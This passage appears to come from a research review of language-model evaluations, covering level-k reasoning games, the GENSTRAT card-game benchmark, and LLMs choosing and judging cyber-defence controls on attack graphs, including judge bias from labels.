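When given a description of the opponent, Qwen and DeepSeek stayed close to the right level as the required depth increased. Gemma did too, but became less accurate at levels 9 and 10. Sonnet matched the required level up to level 4, then typically played one level too low. Counting answers within one level of the right one as correct would raise Sonnet's scores to between 91% and 100%.

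The wording of the test changes at exactly the point where Sonnet falls short, so its result may not show a limit on its depth of reasoning. When the correct play is level 4 or lower, the prompt describes the opponent in everyday language, for example as a basic strategic thinker. From level 5 on, it only calls the opponent Level 4, Level 5 and so on. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate depth from wording here. Sonnet may have taken the number as the level it should play itself, which would leave it exactly one level short. Its results without any description of the opponent support this reading. In the modified 11–20 game it rose from 49% to 81%, so it could evidently reach the deeper levels.

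Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the agents acted on their stated reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each agent's reasoning without seeing its final choice and extracted the move the agent expected from its opponent. When the opponent was described, the level implied by this expectation matched the level of the action at almost every depth. When Sonnet went wrong, it got each best response right but worked through too few of them. The true agreement is probably somewhat lower than measured, because the comparison leaves out cases in which the reasoning or the action did not correspond to a single level.

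When the models had only past moves to work from, their accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in the auction and below 3% in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's level from its play is much harder for the models. However, they count only the next step in the sequence as correct, which is the best response only if the opponent never errs. They publish the payoffs and the error formula, so the average earnings from other choices are easy to calculate. These examples use the lowest amount of noise.

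| Game | Opponent | Choice scored as correct | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash demand | Level 1, usually demands 19 | 18, earns 5.9 | 15, earns 10.5 |
| All-pay auction | Level 1, usually bids 1 | 2, earns 7.4 | 3, earns 8.1 |
| Modified 11–20 | Level 9, usually requests 52 | 50, earns 68.3 | 70, earns 70 |

In the Nash demand game, the level-1 opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and otherwise usually demands a little less, so a demand of 18 often gets nothing and a demand of 15 earns nearly twice as much. In the auction, the best bid is one higher than the bid scored as correct. This could explain why accuracy in the auction rises to between 77.5% and 89.5% when answers within one level count as correct.

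In the modified 11–20 game, the models identified the level-9 opponent's usual request almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50, the answer scored as correct. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 answer. Yet a request of 50 earns 74 when the opponent asks for 52, which happens about 76% of the time, and usually only 50 otherwise. A request of 70 always earns 70, slightly more than the average for 50, so most of these supposed failures were better choices than the "correct" answer.

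The same problem affects a finding about the agents' reasoning. DeepSeek gave the scored answer 21.4% of the time when its written reasoning included what the opponent might expect of it, and 10.4% of the time otherwise. The other three models showed the same tendency. This links such reasoning to following the level-k sequence, but not necessarily to playing well. Scoring each choice by its regret against the opponent's actual mix of moves would directly measure how well the agents played.

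## GENSTRAT: generated card games measured on five axes

Small games with known solutions are easy to score, but there are few of them, and the famous ones often appear in language models' training data. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten well-known games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards. In the four games with no randomness or hidden information, GPT-4 and its contemporaries lost nearly every match to Monte Carlo tree search, which picks moves by simulating many continuations. In most of the other games, they did about as well as it did.

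*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers all 144 types of game in which two players with two choices each rank the four outcomes without ties, and tests whether models can find the equilibria. This fixed set soon became too easy. In a later version, Qwen3-32B answered 99% of the basic questions perfectly. Familiarity is also a problem, as *OmniGameArena* (2026) reports that a model shown only screenshots from existing game benchmarks readily recognised the games and recalled their rules.

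Procedural generation, in which a program builds new games by making random choices within set rules, avoids both problems. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 games and measured how often models beat trained opponents. The checks left only 126 games and cut the share of combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because their winning conditions were harder to program. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 474 generated games selected partly by how GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 performed on them, so the selection depends on which models were available at the time. In *Agentick* (2026), average success on generated single-player tasks fell from 55% at the easiest of four levels to 17% at the hardest, but each level changes several features at once, so the fall can't be attributed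 to any one of them.

GENSTRAT, the generator built by Shadarevian and colleagues, produces card games and measures each one on five separate axes, without using any model's results.

### From 12,351 seeds to 50 games

Every game in the main benchmark is a zero-sum betting game for two players with hidden cards. The generator starts from a graph of phases, such as betting rounds, auctions and rounds in which both players choose at once. It then samples the cards, hand sizes, betting order, chances to look at the opponent's hand, scoring rules and conditions that decide which phase comes next. Each component has its own text, which the generator can assemble into a complete rulebook. Given the stored settings and a whole number called the seed, the generator can reproduce the game exactly.

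Random combinations often make poor games, so the program plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if:

- players average more than ten moves each
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner
- more than 40% of the conditions come out the same way over 85% of the time
- more than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals
- some branch of the rules can never occur.

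Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. The researchers then chose 50 by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the game farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. They measured distance on six preliminary axes that took less computation than the final five. This method spreads the games widely, which helps estimate the effect of each axis. It also favours unusual games, so a model's average over the 50 may differ from its average over random games from the generator.

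In 34 of the 50 games, the automatically assembled rulebook omitted or misstated a detail, such as whether a prize card is random. A software bug also affected about 1% of matches. In reruns with corrected text and software, no model moved more than one place in the ranking.

### What the models play

The game from seed 4643 uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. The two players, called Alice and Bob, each start with 10 chips, put 3 in the pot and receive three cards. If nobody folds, the hand with more points wins the pot. Jacks count 11, queens 12 and kings 13, but each king also carries a 3-point penalty, so it is worth no more than a 10. A pair of jacks adds 3 points.

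Some hands let a player look at one of the opponent's cards before the betting. Alice can look if her three cards share a suit, which happens in 1 deal in 7. Bob can look if he has at least two clubs or three hearts, which happens in 4 deals in 7.

The game has up to two betting rounds. Players can bet any amount in the first round and only 1 chip at a time in the second. Between rounds, each player may look at a random card in the other's hand, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and then both draw a card. The draw empties the deck and leaves each player with four of the eight cards. Each can then work out the other's hand exactly, so looking at a card beforehand gives them no extra information.

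However, betting stops early if either player has 3 chips or fewer after the first round. A first bet of 4 chips, if called, ends the betting and leaves the cards hidden. To choose a first bet well, a player has to consider whether a second round would help it.

More phases can follow the betting. If either player holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. Bob can gain a chip by choosing Press as long as Alice has one left. If Alice holds a king, each player may also swap a random card with the other. Because the rules treat the two players differently, each model needs to play both seats for a fair comparison.

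### Measuring complexity by simulation

To measure the axes, the researchers simulated play by simple strategies. They drew 200 random strategies, kept the 100 that did best against a player that moves at random, and used those 100 plus the random player.

| Axis | What it is meant to capture | How the simulation measures it |
|---|---|---|
| State space | Size of the game as a player sees it | Logarithm of the number of distinct situations that arise in 3,000 deals of random play |
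| Temporal contingency | How much the best action depends on the rest of the deal | Share of payoff variation due to the interaction between the action and what follows |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions depends on the opponent | Typical size of the change in that comparison from one opponent to another |
| Information | Value of using one's own cards | Loss of a search program that ignores its own hand when it simulates the deal |
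| Precision | Cost of a near miss | Payoff of the best action minus the average of its neighbours, such as slightly larger or smaller bets |

Temporal contingency turns out to matter most. The simulation tries each action $a$ under many versions $c$ of the rest of the deal, with different hidden cards, opponents and later choices. The variance of the payoff then splits into three parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_a + V_c + V_{a \times c}.$$

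$V_a$ comes from some actions being better on average, $V_c$ from luck that affects all actions equally, and $V_{a \times c}$ from changes in how the actions compare. Temporal contingency is the average of $V_{a \times c}/V_{\text{total}}$ over the decisions in a game.

Suppose betting earns 4 or 0, depending on what follows, and checking earns 2 or −2 in the same two cases. Betting is always better by 2, so the interaction and the score are both zero. Now suppose betting earns 3 or −1 and checking always earns 1. Neither action is better on average, and the right choice depends entirely on what follows. Luck and the interaction each contribute 1 to the total variance of 2, so the score is 0.5.

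The score depends on hidden cards as well as planning, although its name suggests only planning. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that guessing a coin toss would score the maximum of 1, though it involves no planning.

A high score for opponent dependence does not mean that a game rewards knowing the opponent. The researchers separately calculated how much a player could gain by choosing the best action against a particular simulated opponent instead of the best action against all of them. In every game, the gain was at most 0.05 standard deviations of the payoff, so knowing the opponent gave almost no advantage against these random strategies.

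### Twelve models and 40,412 matches

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. In a paired deal, two models play twice under the same random conditions, swapping seats between matches. The final data contain 20,206 paired deals, or 40,412 matches. At each turn, a model receives the rulebook, the information the rules allow it to have and a list of legal moves. It has no memory of earlier deals and no information about which model it is facing.

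A regression then finds the strengths that best fit the chip margins. The margin is the winner's gain plus the loser's loss, so a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's gains half a chip per deal on average. The strengths add up to zero.

| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
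| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

*Joined in September.

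The broad tiers are reliable, but the order of the top models is uncertain. The September models each met only three to five opponents, and usually just one in any given game, so their intervals are wide. Llama is an outlier, and the other eleven models range only from +0.50 to −0.79.

The ranking also depends on counting chips rather than just wins. Some models win often but by small amounts, so a ranking fitted to wins alone has a rank correlation of 0.77 with this one (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The choice of games usually matters little. Rankings from random sets of 12 games had a median correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. With 5 games the median was 0.89, but one set in twenty fell below about 0.68.

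### Do harder games separate the models?

The researchers combined the axes into a single difficulty score, choosing the weights that best captured how differently the models responded to each axis. Temporal contingency received a weight of +0.35 and state space +0.29, while precision received −0.19. On the eight games with the highest difficulty scores, including seed 4643, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.6 chips, 1.7 times the gap of 3.3 chips on all 50 games.

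Since the weights come from model results, the score could pick out games on which models differed by chance. To check this, the researchers learned the weights on half the games and used them to choose hard games from the other half. The gap was still 5.2 chips. It was also 5.2 chips on the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a selection that uses no model results. But when all five axes had equal weight, the gap was only 3.85 chips, about 1.2 times the overall figure. This suggests that the gap widens with temporal contingency, and probably state space, more than with complexity in general.

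Part of the widening comes from larger stakes. If a game doubles every bet, the chip margins double even though nobody plays differently. When each game's margins were divided by the standard deviation of its payoffs under random play, the gap on the eight hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap, with an interval of 1.23 to 1.50. The ratio was 1.12 when the margins were divided by the standard deviation of the tournament's own margins. This figure is probably too low, because differences between models increase that standard deviation.

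Llama alone does not explain the pattern, because the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.5, the next weakest model, also grew, from about 1.3 chips to 2.7. The intervals of the top six models still overlap on the hardest games, so these games distinguish strong models from weak ones but do not show which model is strongest.

### Capability profiles and local jaggedness

A capability profile describes how a model's strength changes along each axis. For model $m$ and game $g$, Shadarevian and colleagues fit

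$$\text{strength}_m(g) = b_m + b_{m,1}\,z_1(g) + b_{m,2}\,z_2(g) + \dots + b_{m,5}\,z_5(g) + \text{error},$$

where $b_m$ is the model's average strength over the 50 games and $z_a(g)$ is the game's score on axis $a$, in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient $b_{m,a}$ is the number of chips the model gains or loses, relative to the other models, when that score rises by one standard deviation.

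For temporal contingency, the coefficient was +0.37 for GPT-5.4 and −0.63 for Llama. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-ranking model, gained 0.19 chips per standard deviation of information. Of the 60 coefficients, 11 were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, including six for temporal contingency.

The profiles mostly reflect one common pattern, in which stronger models pull further ahead as temporal contingency and state space increase. This pattern accounts for 38% of the variation in the models' standardised results. No two models' profiles are significantly similar once this pattern is removed, although 50 games may be too few to reveal weaker patterns.

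The state-space coefficients partly reflect how much the models have to read. Rulebooks range from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and their length has a correlation of 0.82 with state space. When the researchers added rulebook length to the regression, Llama's state-space coefficient shrank from −0.51 to −0.20, so much of its apparent difficulty with large games may come from their long instructions. Qwen's coefficient became more negative, going from about −0.2 to −0.57. The temporal coefficients hardly changed.

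Two games can have similar scores on all five axes and still suit a model very differently. To measure this, the researchers predict a model's strength on each game from a smooth surface fitted to the other 49. Local jaggedness is the spread of the prediction errors $r_m(g)$ after subtracting the average sampling variance:

$$J_m = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_g\, r_m(g) - \mathrm{Mean}_g\, \mathrm{se}_m(g)^2\right)}.$$

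The units are standard deviations of the payoff under random play. Llama scored 0.35 and Qwen 0.17, while the strongest models from April scored between 0.08 and 0.12. The method cannot detect differences below about 0.1, so it does not rank the strong models. In a test on artificial data, a smooth but curved trend produced a score of 0.11, so the strong models' scores may not reflect real jumps. The surface also explains at most 44% of any model's variation across games, so knowing a new game's scores on the five axes would give only a rough forecast of how well a particular model will play it.

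Seed 4968 shows how a strong model can do badly on a simple game. The game has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the rules publicly reveal who holds the queen. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, in which a player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. But Llama always called with the queen, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama. Astra's strength on this game was −0.95. GPT-5.4 derived the same equilibrium and chose to fold the queen when the opponent bet, which worked well because most opponents bet only with the king.

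### Knowing the opponent and thinking longer

Comparisons across games cannot establish why models do better or worse, because games differ in many ways at once. In two experiments, the researchers changed one feature and kept the deals the same.

In the first experiment, three models wrote complete strategies for both seats in 20 games, and the game software played them. Models played against these strategies with or without a full description of the strategy in the prompt. The description raised the chip margin by 0.72 per game (interval 0.19 to 1.30). The estimated gain was 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.45 for Llama, but only GPT-5.4's was significant by itself.

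On five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each strategy. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description of the strategy and 0.81 without it, and Sonnet scored 1.01 and 0.71. (Scores slightly above 1 come from sampling error.) These stronger models easily found a good response once they knew the strategy. Llama scored 0.53 both times, so it apparently could not use the description on these games.

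The other experiment compared low and high thinking budgets, meaning how much reasoning a model may do before it moves.

| Model | Gain from the higher budget (chips per game) | 95% interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

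All four estimates are positive, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the budget had no effect. The only clearly significant gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is based on three games. More thinking probably helps, but the experiment is too small to show how much or in which games.

GENSTRAT also examines what models reason about. Another model scored 9,778 reasoning traces from 0 to 3 for attention to the opponent, to private cards and to future play. An extra point for reasoning about private cards was associated with 1.15 more chips on games in the top third for information than on other games. For reasoning about future play, the difference was 0.93 chips on games in the top third for temporal contingency. There was no such association for reasoning about the opponent.

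These correlations have another plausible explanation, which is that a model may discuss its hand at length when it holds cards that will decide the deal. The lack of a correlation for opponents is also weak evidence that models reason about them badly, since a single deal gives a model at most a few moves to learn how its opponent plays.

### How close to perfect play?

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (interval −0.24 to 0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

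As in the two-server game, breaking even with an equilibrium opponent shows only that nearly all of a player's moves are best responses to the equilibrium. The player may still be exploitable. The researchers also counted how many of 66,306 decisions from the tournament had zero regret, assuming that both sides played the rest of the deal at equilibrium.

| Models | Easiest third of games | Hardest third of games |
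|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 98% | 93% |
| Weakest | 89% | 69% |

GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions overall and in at least 98.6% in each third of the games, grouped by difficulty. The figures for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games, because the others were too large to solve on one machine. The models differ most in those unsolved games, where testers can only compare them with each other, so even the best model could be far from perfect. The regret measure would also rate Astra's unprofitable bluffs against Llama as perfect play, because the equilibrium strategy includes bluffing with a jack.

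Models rarely randomise as equilibrium play requires. When the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times in situations that call for a mixed strategy, Astra varied its answer in only 9% of those situations. An ideal opponent could exploit this lack of variation to gain just 0.02 chips per deal against Astra and 0.13 against the weakest models. These figures assume that the model plays the equilibrium strategy everywhere else, so they do not measure its full exploitability.

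Near-perfect results on these games do not carry over to every solvable game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) used the PlyBench framework to test models on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent. But in Connect Four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 won none of their 30 games against tree search and lasted only about ten moves each, while perfect play lasts at least 20.

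Match length may explain much of the contrast. GENSTRAT's move counts imply about 2.4 decisions per player per match, so its games require careful reading and reasoning about hidden cards but little sustained play. A model that errs in 2% of its decisions will usually finish such a match without a mistake, but it has about a one in three chance of making at least one in 20 moves.

Rada and Lisý also tested whether models rely on having seen a game before. In one disguised version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. In a harder version, every number is 5 higher and the winning total is 30. On the harder version, GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 79%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 96% to 99%. Most results changed little, which suggests that the models' mistakes do not come only from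 misremembering a familiar board. The test cannot rule out memory altogether, because models often recognised the disguised game and could have used what they knew about it.

### Predicting results on new games

The researchers drew ten new games from the generator and, before any model played them, predicted each model's strength on them from the original 50 games. The rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.99. On ten generated card games without betting, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the original ranking.

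Six further games differed more: three card games with new rules, a board game on hexagons, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. The last two are not zero-sum. The correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and was 0.95 for the six combined.

Better models tend to be better at everything, so such agreement might only reflect general ability. The researchers therefore controlled for scores on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the GENSTRAT ranking. With this control, the correlation between the GENSTRAT ranking and results on the six new games was still 0.90, with a wide interval of 0.34 to 1.00 because only ten models took part. The card games therefore seem to measure something beyond general ability, though how much it matters is uncertain.

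Predictions for one model on one game are much less reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten on the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth on the three new card games. DeepSeek V3.1, below average in the main tournament, came third on one of those card games. In the negotiation, the original ranking, which reflects skill at winning chips, correlated at 0.82 with a model's own earnings but at only 0.54 with the total value the two sides created.

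## Choosing defences on attack graphs of growing size

Organisations usually can't afford to block every route an attacker could take through their network. An attack graph maps these routes. Each node is a state the attacker can reach, such as control of a workstation, and each edge is a step from one state to another that succeeds with some probability. If testers assume values for these probabilities, they can compute the best protections for a given budget and compare a language model's choice with this answer.

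In August 2026, Malacaria and Zhang made this comparison with four commercial chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The models chose protections for seven attack graphs, judged the resulting strategies, and wrote programs to solve the same kind of problem. The models picked each set of protections in a single reply, so the study tests planning but not the ability to carry out a defence step by step.

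### The attacker's best remaining path

In security planning, a control is a protection such as multi-factor authentication or network segmentation. Each control has an effectiveness value, which multiplies the attacker's chance of success on every step that the control covers. A lower value means a stronger control, since a value of 0.1 cuts the chance to a tenth and a value of 0.9 barely reduces it.

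Let $\pi_e$ be the attacker's chance of success on step $e$ without any controls, $C_e$ the controls that cover this step, $f_c$ the effectiveness of control $c$, and $x$ the set of controls that the defender buys. The attacker's chance on the step is then

$$p_e(x) = \pi_e \prod_{c \,\in\, x \cap C_e} f_c.$$

An attacker has to succeed at every step of a path, so the chance of completing a path $\omega$ is the product of the chances of its steps. Risk is the largest of these products over all paths from the entry point to the target:

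$$r(x) = \max_{\omega} \prod_{e \in \omega} p_e(x).$$

The maximum comes from treating the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker sees which controls the defender bought and takes the best remaining path. The defender looks for the set of controls with the lowest $r(x)$ within two budgets, one for purchase costs and one for indirect costs such as disruption to normal work.

Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, work through a small example that the chatbot study also uses. An attacker outside the network wants to reach a database and can attack it directly, go through a router, go through a workstation, or use the router to reach the workstation. Without controls every step succeeds. The defender can afford two of four controls, $c_1$ to $c_4$, with effectiveness values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. (The 2026 version sets $c_3$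 to 0.1, which does not change the answer.)

| Controls bought | Attacker's best remaining path | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ and $c_3$ | Through the router or the workstation | 0.4 |
| $c_2$ and $c_3$ | Through the router or the workstation | 0.5 |
| $c_3$ and $c_4$ | Through the router | 1 |
| Any pair without $c_3$ | Directly to the database | 1 |

Only $c_3$ covers the direct path, so the defender has to buy it. The other control should be $c_1$ rather than $c_4$, which is four times as strong but leaves the path through the router open. A defender that bought the two strongest controls would get no protection against a well-informed attacker.

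On larger graphs, Malacaria and Zhang used the solver from *Scalable min-max multi-objective cyber-security optimisation over probabilistic attack graphs* (Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria, 2019). The solver takes logarithms to turn the products into sums, then merges the defender's and attacker's problems into one. According to Zhang and Malacaria, it can solve a random graph of 20,000 nodes with 37 controls in under four minutes, so a computer can find the reference answer on graphs far larger than any in the chatbot study.

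### Seven scenarios and up to four budgets

The seven graphs represent documented kinds of attack, including ransomware, supply-chain compromise, abuse of cloud services and malware on shop payment terminals. They range from 6 nodes and 2 attack paths to 30 nodes and 44 paths. The researchers set four budgets for each graph (tight, moderate, comfortable and generous), except the first, which was too small for the generous budget. This gave 27 problems.

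The prompt described each step, the controls that cover it and their costs. It rated each control's effectiveness, and the confidence in that rating, as high, medium or low. The solver instead used numbers that the models never saw. These rose in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 for high effectiveness with high confidence and 0.2 for high effectiveness with medium confidence to 0.9 for low effectiveness with low confidence.

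Three simple strategies provided further comparisons. The greedy strategy buys the most effective controls, regardless of where they are in the graph. The coverage strategy buys the controls that cover the most steps, without considering effectiveness. For the poor strategy, which is deliberately bad, the researchers searched for a high-risk set of controls that still spends at least 80% of the purchase budget.

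On the four smaller graphs, all four models chose controls that left risk close to the optimum. On the three larger graphs, their choices were clearly further from the optimum, with Claude's the closest. The greedy and coverage strategies were less consistent than the models, each doing well on some graphs and badly on others.

The gap appears on the larger graphs, but size may not be the only cause, because the seven graphs also differ in attack type, available controls and description length. Each model answered only once per graph, with all the budgets in the same prompt, so the results do not show how much its choices would vary between runs.

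### Models as judges of each other's strategies

Malacaria and Zhang then had ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 judge all eight strategies for each problem, with the source of each strategy hidden. The judges received the full graph, and the prompt defined risk as the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining path. They rated each strategy on a six-point scale from very bad (1) to excellent (6). The table shows the average scores.

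| Strategy | Tight | Moderate | Comfortable | Generous | All budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.71 | 5.43 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Gemini | 4.64 | 4.82 | 4.46 | 4.58 | 4.63 |
| Grok | 4.82 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.92 | 4.56 |
| ChatGPT | 3.89 | 4.68 | 4.79 | 4.71 | 4.51 |
| Claude | 4.14 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Coverage | 3.14 | 4.07 | 4.14 | 4.33 | 3.91 |
| Greedy | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.62 | 3.55 |
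| Poor | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.21 | 1.76 |

The judges easily recognised the poor strategy but compared good ones less reliably. Of the four models, Claude produced the strategies with the lowest risk, but they received the lowest scores. Its rank by score was close to its rank by risk on the smaller graphs but about two places too low on the larger ones. In individual cases, the researchers found that Claude had often combined controls with weak ratings into a strong defence. The judges apparently relied on the ratings of the individual controls instead of working out their joint effect.

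The overall agreement between scores and risk was also weaker on larger graphs. Their rank correlation ranged from −0.56 to −0.87 on the four smaller graphs, where −1 would mean that the judges always rated lower-risk strategies higher, and from −0.27 to −0.36 on the three larger ones. These figures probably understate the agreement on graphs of every size, because they pool all the budgets, whereas the judges were prompted to compare strategies within a budget.

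With a generous budget, the judges rated the optimal strategy below those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and slightly below coverage. Malacaria and Zhang suggest that any reasonable strategy does well when money is plentiful, which makes the differences hard to see. The risk formula may also contribute, because it counts only the attacker's best path. Once further controls no longer help on that path, strengthening the other paths doesn't lower the calculated risk, but a judge may reasonably prefer a strategy that strengthens them.

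### Labels, names and missing structure

In the cleanest experiments, the researchers kept the strategies the same and changed only what the judges read about them.

| What the judges saw | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Optimal strategy labelled "optimal" | +0.98 |
| Poor strategy labelled "optimal" | +1.68 |
| Optimal strategy labelled "poor" | −0.44 |

Falsely labelling the poor strategy "optimal" raised its average score from 1.76 to 3.44, and in 26% of cases the judges scored it above the unlabelled true optimum. The prompt contained everything needed to see that the strategy was bad, and the judges usually saw this when there was no label, though a judge might have taken the word "optimal" as evidence that somebody had already computed the answer.

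The label had a larger effect when the prompt was less specific. When the prompt asked about strengths and weaknesses without mentioning risk reduction, the poor strategy beat the optimum in 43% of cases. When the judges also gave numerical scores instead of choosing a rating, the poor strategy won in 71% of cases, averaging 5.30 against the optimum's 4.74. Part of this increase came from the scoring method rather than the label. Even without a label, the poor strategy averaged 3.32 under numerical scoring, so the judges were already separating good strategies from bad ones less clearly.

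Replacing the names of familiar controls with "control_1", "control_2" and so on barely changed the scores, which were 4.77 for the optimal strategy, 3.77 for the greedy one and 1.82 for the poor one, so the judges were not simply rewarding well-known products. When the researchers also removed the graph, the greedy strategy rose to 5.42 and the optimal one fell to 4.31. Malacaria and Zhang conclude that the models need explicit structure to evaluate a defence. However, judges without the graph have no information about which paths a control covers, so it is sensible for them to favour the controls that are strongest individually.

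Models can partly fill in missing structure. The researchers asked them to reconstruct the attack graphs from partial descriptions, and the same four models scored the results out of 10. Overall fidelity averaged 7.57 when the prompt described the scenario and its controls, and 6.03 when it gave only the names of the controls. The realism of the attack paths fell less, from 9.11 to 8.54. These scores may be too high, since judges with the same background knowledge could find the same wrong graph plausible.

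To look for self-preference, the researchers put each model's name on another model's strategy. They then compared the score the named model gave it with the score the strategy had received earlier, when it was anonymous. On average, ChatGPT scored strategies with its name on them 0.33 higher and Claude 0.11 higher, while Gemini scored them 0.26 lower and Grok 0.19 lower. The overall average change was zero.

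A larger experiment found that models do favour work they believe is their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models picked sets of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 and scored the sets from 1 to 7. Because all the models picked from the same sentences, a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that hardly distinguished between sets.

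They then took sets that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The judge's own sets averaged 4.92 with the first label and 4.50 with the second, and other models' sets averaged 4.91 and 4.48. The label therefore changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. Malacaria and Zhang could easily have missed an effect this size with only 27 comparisons per judge. They also used real model names, which carry reputations that the anonymous phrases do not.

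### Solving the problem with a program

In another experiment, Malacaria and Zhang asked the four models to write a general solver and ran each program on 36 random graphs, four at each size from 10 to 90 nodes. The number of controls grew from 5 to 45 and the average number of edges from 14 to 793. Each program had 1,500 seconds per graph.

Every program that finished in time found an optimal set of controls. ChatGPT's program ran out of time on one 70-node graph, and Gemini's on seven of the larger graphs. On the graphs of 70 to 90 nodes, the programs by Claude and Grok typically took about eight times as long as the purpose-built solver. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok independently used the same logarithm trick as Khouzani and colleagues, but left out the step that merges the two players' problems. Gemini's program searched through sets of controls, which was fast on small graphs but slowed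 as the number of controls grew.

The models could therefore write correct code for graphs three times the size of the largest one in the choice experiment, where their direct answers fell short. They probably did not misunderstand the goal in that experiment. But the programs received exact effectiveness values, while the models choosing directly had only high, medium and low ratings. Giving the models the exact values, with and without a tool for running code, would show whether the difference comes from the missing values or from the difficulty of calculating without a program.

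### What the optimum can stand for

The missing numbers matter because the best choice depends on how the ratings are converted to numbers. Suppose a defender can protect a path with either one control of high effectiveness and medium confidence or, for the same price, two of medium effectiveness and high confidence. On the solver's scale, the first option leaves the attacker a 0.2 chance of success and the second leaves $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so two controls are better. A model that took medium effectiveness to mean 0.5 would get 0.25 for the second option and prefer one control. Such differences in conversion are more likely to change the answer on graphs with many controls, so they could account for some of the gap on the larger graphs.

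The true values are also uncertain. Zhang and Malacaria point out that security metrics rely heavily on expert judgement. For example, nobody can tell whether a firewall that has never failed is very strong or has never faced a capable attacker. In the four-node example, suppose every effectiveness value could be up to 50% too high or too low. If $c_1$ were really 0.6 and $c_2$ 0.25, the supposedly optimal pair $c_1$ and $c_3$ would leave a risk of 0.6, which is 2.4 times the risk with $c_2$ and $c_3$.

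Errors of up to 50% in the estimated effectiveness of defences usually matter less than ignoring the attack graph. Zhang and Malacaria tested several strategies on random 50-node graphs with errors in this range. In one set of 20 graphs, the average risk was 0.418 with the greedy strategy, 0.071 with the solver's optimum for the estimated values, and 0.062 with the best method that planned for uncertainty. Doing much better than the greedy strategy is therefore more reliable evidence of good planning than matching the optimum exactly.

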